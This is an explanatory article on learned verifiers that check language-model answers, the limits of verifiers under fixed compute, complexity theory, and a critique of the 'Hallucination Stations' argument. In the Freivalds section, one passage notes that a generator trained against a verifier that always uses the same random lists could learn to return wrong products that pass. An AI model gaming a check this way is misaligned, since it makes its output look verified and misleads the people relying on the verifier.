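# Limits of learned verifiers under fixed compute, and how to detect their errors on hard cases

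## What is a learned verifier, and what is fixed when its compute is fixed?

A learned verifier is a model trained or prompted to judge whether an answer from another model, called the generator, is correct. Both are usually large language models, which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One network can do either job, and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used each of 15 models as both. A generator takes a problem and returns an answer, with some randomness, so two attempts can differ. A verifier takes the problem and one answer, and returns either a verdict (accept or reject) or a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the answer is correct.

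A learned verifier makes most sense where checking an answer is easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between checking and producing. In a factual gap, a model can confirm that Paris is the capital of France but may fail to produce the name when asked. In a computational gap, it can confirm that a solution meets a set of conditions, though finding that solution would have taken a long search. In an aesthetic gap, it can prefer prose that is better than any it can write. A cap on the verifier's compute most directly affects the computational gap.

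Developers use verifiers for three main jobs. The simplest is picking the best of several answers written by a generator. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Verifiers*, used a trained verifier to choose among answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which raised the share of grade-school mathematics problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. A verifier can also supply the reward when a generator learns by trial and error. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes a single model built both to grade benchmarks and to give rewards during training. The third job is overseeing work that people cannot check unaided. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, expect human evaluators to need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty.

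### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in what they judge and in whether they write anything before judging. *ScalePRM* (2025) gives exact formats for three kinds. A whole-answer verifier, or "outcome reward model", reads a problem and a solution and outputs Yes or No for whether the answer is correct. A step verifier, or "process reward model", marks each step of the solution as correct or incorrect and then gives a final verdict. The third kind is a step verifier that writes out its reasons before marking each step.

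Step verifiers need a label for every step, and these are expensive to get from people. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes the usual cheaper method. A model continues the solution from a given step a fixed number of times, and the step is labelled correct if at least one continuation reaches a valid final answer. The label therefore depends on the model that writes the continuations. On a hard problem, a correct step can be labelled incorrect because none of the model's continuations reaches a valid answer.

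Whether the verifier writes out its reasoning matters more for compute. A single-pass verifier scores an answer in one run through the network, without writing any reasoning. Many of these are classifiers that output a number directly. Others are ordinary language models that answer Yes or No, and the probability of the token "Yes" serves as the score. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

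An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the difference. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and buys three streaming services instead. One costs $10 a month, and the other two cost $10 each, less 20% for taking them together. The generator's solution ignored the word "each", priced the pair at $8 and gave Tim's savings as $42 instead of $34. A single-pass verifier scored this answer 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the pair costs $16, and its score, averaged over many samples, was 0.0015. One example proves little, and Zhang and colleagues chose this one to illustrate the difference.

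Scores from different verifiers do not always mean the same thing. The reward models in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) rate how well a response fits human preferences, on scales that vary with the training method. The paper's language-model judges reason first, then return only a yes or no. A preference rating is not the probability that a response is correct, and should not be read as one without further work.

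Some verifiers also see a reference answer, a solution already known to be right. They have to compare the proposed answer with the reference, but they don't have to solve the problem again. The comparison can require recognising that "120 minutes" matches "2 hours", which V and colleagues point out is difficult for simple rules. A reference-free verifier sees only the problem and the proposed answer, so it may have to handle the difficulty of the problem itself. Here, "verifier" means the reference-free kind unless stated otherwise. Researchers can still measure its errors by testing it on problems with known answers without showing it those answers, as Zhou and colleagues did.

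### What a compute budget caps

Fixed compute means a cap, set in advance, on the verifier's size, the number of tokens it writes and the number of samples per case. These caps have different effects, and any one of them can constrain the verifier even when the others do not.

A network is a stack of layers. To produce one token, it runs through the stack once, and the number of layers is the same for a ten-word problem and a ten-page one. Depth therefore limits how many operations can follow one another in a single run. The number of adjustable parameters limits how much the network can store. Writing tokens partly gets around the depth limit, because the network reads back each token it has written and later runs can build on earlier ones. In sampling, the verifier judges the same answer several times independently, and the user averages the scores or takes a majority vote.

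Suppose a verifier has to confirm that a proposed route visits each of 1,000 cities exactly once. It checks off one city per written token and can write at most 500 tokens, so it gets only halfway. Drawing 32 samples does not help, because they all stop halfway and none can use the work of another. Now suppose the cap is 5,000 tokens, but the verifier loses its place in one run out of five. The token budget is now ample, and accuracy is limited by the number of samples. A majority vote over 32 samples is almost always correct, provided the errors are independent. If the task instead requires knowing which of two towns with the same name the customer meant, and the network never learned this, neither more tokens nor more samples may help.

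Zhang and colleagues varied all three. They trained verifiers with roughly 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters, compared versions with and without written reasoning, and drew between 1 and 32 samples per answer. Performance generally improved with larger models, written reasoning and more samples. Even two samples beat a single run in which the verifier always wrote its most probable next token. However, these average gains do not show which cap limited the verifier on any particular answer.

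Published accuracy figures can hide the effect of a token cap. When a verifier in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues reached its token limit before giving a verdict, they counted the result as half an acceptance and half a rejection. This convention is reasonable, but the resulting averages don't distinguish a verifier that never finished from one that finished and guessed.

### Error rates, calibration and difficulty

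We can define the measures with an invented example. Five generators each make ten attempts at problem A and ten at problem B, which gives 100 answers. A verifier gives each answer one of four scores and accepts answers that score above 0.5.

| Verifier's score | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (accept) | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| 0.60 (accept) | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 0.20 (reject) | 4 | 16 | 20% |
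| 0.05 (reject) | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| All answers | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The base rate is the share of answers that are correct before any checking, here 50%. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here 15 of 50, or 30%. Many papers instead report the true negative rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects. It equals one minus the false positive rate, here 70%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 45 of 60, or 75%.

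A verifier is calibrated when its scores match how often the answers given those scores are correct. This verifier is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers scored 0.90 are correct, as are 60% of those scored 0.60, and the same holds for the other scores. Real verifiers are not, so their calibration error is measured with a formula. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. One common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For this table, it is about 87%.

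A verifier can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. One that gave every answer here 0.50 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Changing the four scores to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 would keep discrimination at 87% but leave the scores badly calibrated.

Difficulty is how rarely a varied set of generators solves a problem, measured without using the verifier's verdicts. If 45 of 50 attempts at problem A are correct and only 5 of 50 at problem B, then B is much harder. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty this way, with 64 attempts per model on each problem, and averaged the success rates over the models, so a high number on their scale means an easy problem. The measure excludes the verifier's verdicts because if "hard" meant "the verifier gets it wrong", the finding that verifiers fail on hard problems would be true by definition.

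Base rates usually fall as problems get harder, and this alone changes some of the measures. If 10 of 100 answers to problem B are correct and the verifier treats correct and wrong answers exactly as before, it accepts 9 of the correct answers and 27 of the 90 wrong ones. Both error rates are unchanged, but precision drops from 75% to 25%, and an answer that scores 0.90 is now correct only half the time. Zhou and colleagues avoided this effect in their comparisons by testing verifiers, where they could, on four correct and four wrong answers to each problem. This makes their rates easier to compare across problems, but calculating a verifier's precision in use requires the real base rate.

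### P, NP, coNP and certificates

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, mostly for yes-or-no questions. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Computer scientists treat P as the rough boundary of what can be computed efficiently.

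NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given a certificate, which is extra information such as a written proof. Arora and Barak (2007) define the class in their textbook *Computational Complexity* using a polynomial-time checking algorithm M. The answer for an input x is "yes" exactly when M accepts the pair (x, u) for at least one reasonably short string u. For coNP, the answer is "yes" exactly when M accepts the pair for every such u. The "no" answers in coNP therefore have short certificates, because a single u that M rejects proves the answer is "no".

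The travelling salesman problem illustrates this. One version of the problem is to decide whether a round trip can visit every city on a list once and be no longer than 1,000 km. This question is in NP, and the certificate is the route itself. Anyone can quickly tick off the cities, add up the distances and compare the total with 1,000. A second question is whether a particular route is the shortest. If it is not, a shorter route proves that quickly. If it is, the claim covers every other possible route, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for all maps. *NPC Pill #2* (2014) proves that this second question is coNP-complete, meaning that it is at least as hard as anything else in coNP.

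"Not known" is accurate because whether P equals NP was still an open question in 2026, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ. Most also believe that NP differs from coNP, which Arora and Barak note is a stronger assumption. Davidson and colleagues go too far when they trace the computational gap to P versus NP and call generating a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems. For problems in NP, proving that no polynomial-time method can find solutions would also prove that P differs from NP.

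The textbook also calls M a "verifier", but M never errs, and it receives a certificate whenever one exists. A learned verifier makes mistakes and often gets only an answer with some reasoning, which may not amount to a certificate. M's running time may also grow with the input, whereas a fixed budget does not. Even ticking off cities, which is about as easy as problems in P get, will exhaust a 500-token cap if the list is long enough.

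Complexity classes describe how the computation needed grows over all inputs, and they are a poor guide to the difficulty of any single one. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a team found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, a round trip of 178 days, and proved that it was the shortest, as University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* reports. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found the tour the day after he received the data, according to University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The whole project used roughly 44 years of processor time, most of it on the proof. The team computed a lower bound on the length of any tour, then raised it by adding constraints and splitting the problem into 2,121 cases until it matched the length of Helsgaun's tour. An earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs, a much smaller problem, had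 needed 557,271 cases, and the team does not know how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from luck.

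## Does a verifier inherit the limits of the model it checks?

In the South Korean project, finding the tour took a day, while most of the 44 years of processor time went on proving that no tour is shorter. If checking can take more computation than solving, a second model may be no help with a task that is too hard for the first. Sikka and Sikka (2025) were wrong to argue in *Hallucination Stations* that this is generally true of language models, because checking often takes less computation than solving, and a model that writes out its reasoning can do far more work than they allow for. But for some kinds of answer, nobody knows a way of checking that takes much less computation than solving the problem again.

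### The argument

A language model reads N tokens and represents each one as a list of d numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares every token with every other, which takes on the order of N²·d operations. Sikka and Sikka use this as the estimate of the whole model's computation. The amount of computation does not depend on what the prompt asks. In their measurements, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ran 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy or for a number that satisfies an equation.

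Some tasks need more than N²·d operations, so a model limited to that many must fail at them. The paper's examples include listing every string of a given length, multiplying large matrices by the schoolbook method, and finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Sikka and Sikka cite the time hierarchy theorem, a result from the 1960s, as proof that infinitely many such tasks exist.

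They then consider a second model that checks the first one's answer. The second model has the same compute limit. They argue that checking the answer to a task that takes cubic compute would in general take at least cubic compute too, so the second model cannot reliably check the first.

The measured figure does not fit the formula N²·d. With N = 17, N² is 289, so d would have to be about 380 million, but this model's d is 3,072. The figure instead fits two operations (one multiplication and one addition) per parameter per token, since the model has about 3.2 billion parameters and 2 × 3.2 billion × 17 is about 1.09×10¹¹. On short prompts, nearly all the work is multiplication by stored parameters, which grows in proportion to N rather than N². The argument can still hold, since it requires only that some ceiling exist, but the ceiling for a 17-token prompt is over 100,000 times higher than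 N²·d.

### Work per token and work per answer

The ceiling applies to one run through the network, which produces one token. In yonkeltron's forum thread on the paper, the commenter hwayne compared the argument to saying that a processor cannot sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. The premise is true of a single cycle, but sorting takes many cycles. Similarly, a generative verifier that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs the network 10,000 times. For the model that Sikka and Sikka measured, this adds at least 6.4×10¹³ operations, nearly 600 times the figure for the 17-token prompt. hwayne added that with enough tokens a model can solve any problem that some algorithm can solve. This is true only in principle, because it also requires unlimited room to store what the model has written.

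Sikka and Sikka give two reasons to doubt that reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer, escape the limit. First, each run through the network is still subject to the same bound, and a single step of the task may exceed it. Second, many complex tasks would need far more reasoning tokens than are available.

The point about single steps matters little for the tasks in the paper. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper never does anything harder than multiplying two digits, and matrix multiplication and route searches break down into small steps in the same way. The point about tokens is sound, but it concerns the budget. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, a verifier will fail on some checks that it would complete with 50,000. The generator and the verifier may also have different caps, so the verifier's ceiling can be lower or higher than the generator's.

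This objection does not apply to a single-pass verifier, because its limit per token is also its limit per answer. Sikka and Sikka's first premise is therefore reasonable for reward models that output a number directly, but wrong for verifiers that reason before giving a verdict.

To support their doubts, Sikka and Sikka cite Apple research in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. Sikka and Sikka call this an inherently exponential computation. It is exponential in the number of disks because the answer is that long. A verifier receives the list of moves as input and has only to confirm that each move is legal and that the last one completes the stack, so its work is proportional to the length of the list. It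 can still run out of tokens before it reaches the end, but checking each move is no harder than writing it was.

### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

The theorem compares two time limits, f and g, which both grow with the length n of the input. If g grows faster than f by more than a logarithmic factor (precisely, if f(n)·log f(n) divided by g(n) shrinks to zero), then some yes-or-no problem can be solved within time g but not within time f. A machine must be able to compute both limits quickly enough, which holds for all the usual ones. Sikka and Sikka leave out the logarithmic factor, but this doesn't affect their argument.

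The proof constructs the problem, whose input is the text of a computer program. The task is to run that program on its own text for up to g steps and then give the opposite of its answer, or "no" if it has not finished. Simulating the program solves this problem in roughly time g. No program Q that runs within the smaller limit f can solve it, because Q gives the wrong answer when the input is its own text. The simulation of Q has time to finish, since f is well below g, so the correct answer is by definition the opposite of what Q returns. If the text of Q is too short for the difference between f and g to matter, blank lines can make it longer.

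The proof needs no unproved assumption, but it only guarantees that hard problems exist. The problem it constructs is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show whether matrix multiplication or delivery routing is also hard. Showing that either is hard would require its own proof that no fast method exists, and such proofs are very rare. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), proving lower bounds for general computers without relying on a hypothesis is far beyond current techniques.

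Sikka and Sikka mostly assume that a task requires as much computation as a known method for doing it. One of their examples shows that the two amounts can differ. They argue, reasonably, that a model cannot list all strings of k tokens drawn from a set of n, because there are nᵏ of them. They then make the same claim about finding how many such strings there are, but that answer is just nᵏ. For n = 2 and k = 10 it is 1,024, and ten doublings are enough to compute it.

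The paper also lists the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in about n³ steps, among tasks that need at least that many steps. For decades most researchers believed that no method could do substantially better. Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic has found a method that takes about n^2.9995 steps when the distances are whole numbers. For a million points this saves less than 1%, even if the new method has no extra overhead, which is too little to matter in practice. But it shows that the lack of a known faster method is a weak basis for claims about what a model can never do.

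The theorem also concerns the worst case. A problem is beyond a time limit if every program within that limit gets some inputs wrong, though a program may still get most of them right. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model given a hard enough task will "unavoidably hallucinate", and they count even an answer that is correct by accident as a hallucination. This definition is unhelpful for a verifier, which has only two possible verdicts and so will often be right even if it guesses. Users need to know how often it is right and on which cases.

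### Large problems come with long inputs

Even schoolbook matrix multiplication requires less computation than a single run of the model, which performs about N²·d operations. Multiplying two n×n matrices this way takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. The prompt has to contain both matrices, which together hold 2n² numbers. At one token per number, N is about 2n², so N²·d is about 4n⁴·d, which is larger than n³ for every n. Sikka and Sikka state their theorem for any task that requires n³ or more operations, where n is less than N. Matrix multiplication meets that condition, yet it requires fewer operations than a single run performs.

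Some models can read a million tokens, which is enough for two matrices of about 700×700. Multiplying these takes 3.4×10⁸ multiplications. The small Llama model runs 6.4×10⁹ operations for each token it reads, so it does more work reading a single matrix entry than multiplying the two matrices requires.

The comparison shows that counting operations does not prove the task impossible, but it does not show that a model can multiply the matrices in one run. The model's operations are multiplications by fixed parameters, in a fixed order, and very few of them correspond to steps of the schoolbook method. The model would also have to write out the n² entries of the product, using at least one token for each.

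The count does rule out tasks that can be stated briefly but take too much computation to carry out. For example, a dozen tokens are enough to request every string of 100 letters, but no compute budget is large enough to produce them all.

### Checking can cost less than solving

The argument is weakest where it moves from solving to checking. hwayne calls this step a standard confusion of the time needed to solve a problem with the time needed to verify a solution. For problems in NP, a certificate can make a "yes" answer quick to check even when nobody knows how to find the certificate quickly. Matrix multiplication, the paper's own example, can also be checked quickly, without a certificate.

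The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in the 1970s. Suppose a generator has multiplied A by B and returned C. The verifier draws a random list r of n zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If C is the true product, the two final lists are identical, so any difference between them means C is wrong. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, so the round takes 3n², and the verifier never computes A times B.

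An example shows how an error can get past a verifier. Let matrix A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let matrix B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the generator returns 51 instead of 50.

| Random list r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
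| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

The wrong entry is in the second column, so the test catches it whenever the second number in r is 1, which happens half the time.

One round misses a wrong product at most half the time, however many errors the product contains. If C differs from the true product at some entry in column j, and every number in r except the j-th is held fixed, then changing the j-th number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two final lists in that entry's row. The difference can therefore be zero for at most one of the two choices.

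Rounds are independent, so the chance that all 20 miss an error is at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 rounds take 20 × 3 × 1,000², or 6×10⁷, multiplications, about one seventeenth of the 10⁹ needed for the schoolbook product. The check takes fewer multiplications than the product only when n is above 60, because 60n² is then less than n³.

The comparison should use the fastest known method of multiplying matrices, not the schoolbook method, which takes about n³ operations. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a method from OpenAI that takes about n^2.25 operations, with a computer-checked proof. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Freivalds' test needs only n² operations per round, so for large enough matrices, checking a product takes fewer operations than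 any method of computing it by additions and multiplications. The corresponding gap between checking and finding solutions to NP problems is still a conjecture.

The error bound holds only if the verifier draws r after the generator has given its final answer. If a verifier always used the same 20 lists, a generator could return a wrong product that passes on all of them, and training a generator against that verifier could push it towards such wrong products. Even when a test takes little compute, a trained network may not use it, because training does not necessarily teach a network everything it could compute in one run.

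### One model as generator and verifier

Experiments on factoring show the same gap in an actual language model. In *Networks of Networks*, Davis, Hanin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the frontier, to factor products of two three-digit primes. It succeeded 3.7% of the time. When it had to judge proposed factorisations, it was right 90.1% of the time, accepting about 97% of the correct ones and rejecting about 90% of the wrong ones. Trying the 143 three-digit primes one after another can take more than a hundred divisions, whereas checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication.

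The overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because if only 3.7% of the proposals are correct, a verifier that rejects everything is 96.3% accurate. The true and false positive rates are better evidence, and they show that GPT-4o could often recognise an answer it could seldom produce. It would still not be a good filter, because at that base rate, a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 10% give a precision of about 27%, so nearly three quarters of the accepted factorisations would be wrong.

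Davis and colleagues also report that showing the verifier up to ten attempts and returning the first one it accepted raised the success rate to 36.6%. This figure is hard to reconcile with the others. If each attempt succeeds 3.7% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts include a correct one only about 31% of the time, so even a perfect verifier could not raise the success rate above that.

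Davis and colleagues conclude from their other tests that verification helps with reasoning and does little for recall. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, they had GPT-4 Turbo judge three attempts at each question. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 80.8% in abstract algebra and from 68.3% to 77.0% in formal logic, but barely changed in world religions or geography. Scores in those two subjects were already high, which left less room for improvement, but college chemistry started at 65.7% and gained only 0.3 points. In an extreme case, they asked a model to pick out a secretly chosen number from other models' guesses, and it did no better than chance because it lacked information that more computation could not supply.

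### Where the limit does carry over

Checking a bare yes-or-no answer is as hard as answering the question. Suppose a generator is asked whether any round trip through a list of cities is shorter than 1,000 km, and it answers "no" without proof. A verifier that could always tell whether this is correct could answer the question itself, by treating acceptance as "no" and rejection as "yes". The time hierarchy theorem therefore applies to verifiers as well. For any time limit, some yes-or-no problems cannot be solved within it, so bare answers to them cannot always be checked within it either. Sikka and Sikka are right in their corollary that some answers are impossible for a given model to check, but their broader statement that such checks fail "in general" is incorrect.

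The paper's example of a hard check is a travelling salesman route that the generator presents as the shortest. The example is well chosen, since nobody knows a short certificate for that claim. But the paper estimates the compute needed for the check by comparing the route with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, or about 6×10¹⁶ for 20 cities. This assumes that the verifier uses no bounds or shortcuts, which rules out every sensible method.

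The Held–Karp method, published in 1962, finds the length of the shortest route without listing every route. It works because the best way to finish a trip depends only on the current city and the cities that remain, not on the order of earlier visits. For every group of cities and each last stop in that group, the method stores the length of the shortest path that starts at home, visits the whole group and ends at that stop. It begins with groups of one city and builds larger groups from smaller ones. This takes about 2ⁿ·n² steps for n cities, after which the verifier compares the shortest length with that of the proposed route.

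The table compares the number of operations in each method with the number the small Llama model would use to read the distances between the cities, at one token per distance and 6.4×10⁹ operations per token.

| Cities | Possible routes | Held–Karp steps | Operations in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8×10⁵ | 1.0×10⁵ | 2.9×10¹¹ |
| 20 | 6.1×10¹⁶ | 4.2×10⁸ | 1.2×10¹² |
| 30 | 4.4×10³⁰ | 9.7×10¹¹ | 2.8×10¹² |
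| 40 | 1.0×10⁴⁶ | 1.8×10¹⁵ | 5.0×10¹² |

Operation counts alone do not determine what a model can verify. At 20 cities, Held–Karp needs fewer steps than even the 1.09×10¹¹ operations that Sikka and Sikka measured for a 17-token prompt, so by their standard the model has more than enough operations. But there is no reason to expect a small language model to certify a 20-city route in one run, because the method has to build up about 5 million stored lengths in order, and the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in a single run.

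By 40 cities, Held–Karp takes more steps than the verifier can perform in one run, and each further city more than doubles the number. The argument is correct that, beyond some number of cities, a verifier with fixed compute that receives only a route cannot use any method known to work on every map to confirm that the route is the shortest. It may do much better on particular maps, as the South Korean team did. A generator could also supply a proof with the route or answer the verifier's questions about it, which would change the verifier's task.

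### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many claims about hard problems rest on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, a standard NP problem that asks whether any assignment of n true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition names three variables and is met if at least one of them has the value it specifies. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. A strong version held that no algorithm keeps a fixed advantage over trying nearly all 2ⁿ assignments as conditions are allowed to name more variables.

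Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI found an algorithm whose exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n). The exponent is a shrinking fraction of n, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for every c, and both versions of the hypothesis fail. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, also with a computer-checked proof. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm for this refutation on October 16 without human input, after writing 14 million tokens.

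Little of the reasoning about verifiers depended on the hypothesis. The time hierarchy theorem is unconditional. P versus NP is still open, because the new running time is larger than any polynomial. Checking that an assignment meets every condition is as easy as before. Fortnow notes that the algorithm does not improve on the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

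Checking a claim that no assignment works does take less computation in theory. Such a claim has no known short certificate, and both new algorithms check it by counting the assignments that do work. The saving has no practical value yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that could fit in a computer's memory.

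The refutation matters more for research on how fast attention can be computed. Several papers had assumed the strong hypothesis to argue that no algorithm can compute attention on N tokens much faster than by comparing all N² pairs. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) points out that the proofs go through an intermediate problem called orthogonal vectors, which is to decide whether two collections, each of n lists of zeros and ones, contain a pair, one from each, with no 1 in the same position. The bounds on attention still follow if researchers assume directly that this problem takes about n² steps. That assumption may well be true, but the refutation removes a major reason to believe it.

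Sikka and Sikka's argument does not depend on these lower bounds on attention, which give the minimum compute needed to run the network. Showing that a verifier is limited requires an upper bound on what the network can work out with that much compute.

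## What can a transformer verifier compute, and what can it learn to check?

Circuit complexity, the study of networks of simple gates, provides such an upper bound. Like those networks, a transformer, the layered design behind nearly all current language models, processes its whole input in a fixed number of stages. If the usual conjectures hold, the bound severely limits a single-pass verifier, but a generative verifier can exceed it with enough tokens. Even a single-pass verifier could in principle check long pieces of work that it could never have produced, as long as they include every step.

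### Constant depth and majority gates

A circuit takes n bits as input and passes them through gates, each of which computes one bit from others. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) uses four kinds of gate: NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 exactly when more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles only one input length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each n. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a family can solve with the same depth for every n and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

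A constant-depth circuit can't work through its input one item at a time, but it can still compute parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of 1s. A person would probably keep a running tally. A TC⁰ circuit instead has one gate for each number k, which tests whether at least k of the bits are 1. (A majority gate can do this if some of its inputs are constants.) A second stage marks the k for which "at least k" is true and "at least k + 1" is false, and an OR gate outputs 1 if the marked k is even. For a million bits the circuit needs a few million gates, but its depth is the same as for ten bits.

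A transformer with a fixed number of layers works similarly. In each layer, attention computes weighted averages of lists of numbers from different positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the result at each position. The layer processes all positions at the same time. The proofs that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey replace each of these operations with a small circuit of constant depth. These circuits need majority gates because the network has to average n numbers. The number of layers is also constant, so the depth of the combined circuit does not grow with the input, and the whole network stays inside TC⁰.

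This result does not depend on any unproved conjecture, but it assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If the precision stays fixed, the network is limited to AC⁰, a provably smaller class without majority gates. The bound is also nearly exact, because each problem in TC⁰ has a transformer that solves it if the lists of numbers can get longer with the input.

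### Which problems lie outside TC⁰

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so claims that a fixed-depth transformer cannot do a particular task usually depend on a conjecture, and the conjecture varies by task. Three classes lie between TC⁰ and P, with each class containing the one before it in the order TC⁰, NC¹, L, NL, P. NC¹ consists of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with log n and each gate takes a bounded number of inputs. L consists of problems that programs can solve with working memory that grows only with log n, and NL also allows those programs to guess.

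| Task | Beyond a fixed-depth transformer that writes nothing if |
|---|---|
| Track the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Decide whether two points in a network of two-way links are connected | TC⁰ ≠ L |
| Decide whether one-way links lead from one point to another | TC⁰ ≠ NL |
| Decide whether a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C" implies a conclusion | TC⁰ ≠ P |

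A proof of the first condition would establish the other three, and most researchers believe all four. Recent progress has not settled them. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The result shows that circuits that add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. It does not separate TC⁰ from any class in the table.

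Even if all four conditions hold, they do not show that a network fails at any particular input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can decide whether points in a graph (a set of points joined by links) are connected if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. So few layers can be enough because once one stage has found all pairs of points at most k links apart, the next can find all pairs at most 2k apart by looking for a shared midpoint. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers, as in some smaller language models, are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers for 2.1 billion, which is two more layers for each doubling of the graph. Depth alone would therefore not stop a large model from solving any connectivity problem that fits in its prompt, but the weights that achieve this are specially constructed,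 and training may not find them.

### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning lets a transformer compute more than its limited depth otherwise allows, and how much more depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the input length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the known results, some of which use a simplified form of attention.

| Tokens written | Problems the transformer can solve |
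|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything that a computer can solve |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds almost nothing because it allows too few different texts. With a vocabulary of two tokens, log₂ n tokens can form only n texts, and with a larger vocabulary the number is still a fixed power of n. A constant-depth circuit can have a separate section for each text, test in parallel whether the network would have written each of its tokens, and select the one text that passes.

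A polynomial number of tokens is enough for P because the tokens can record a computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, moves a head along a tape and changes one symbol at a time. The network writes down each move and change. To find the symbol under the head, it adds up the past moves to get the current position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there.

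Extra samples cannot replace these extra steps. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which the model must identify which one of two points is connected to a third. The paper proves that if TC⁰ does not contain L, a single polynomial-length chain of reasoning can always solve this problem, but a majority vote over polynomially many constant-length chains does hardly better than chance on large graphs. The vote is a majority gate, so the samples and the vote together still form a TC⁰ circuit.

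They also analyse a simplified model in which each reasoning step looks up the neighbours of one point in a graph. If the graph is two separate paths, each 100 links long, 99 lookups always give the right answer, but accuracy with 49 or fewer is exactly 50%. In experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available reasoning model, they found a range of budgets in which offsetting a small cut in reasoning length required a large increase in the number of samples.

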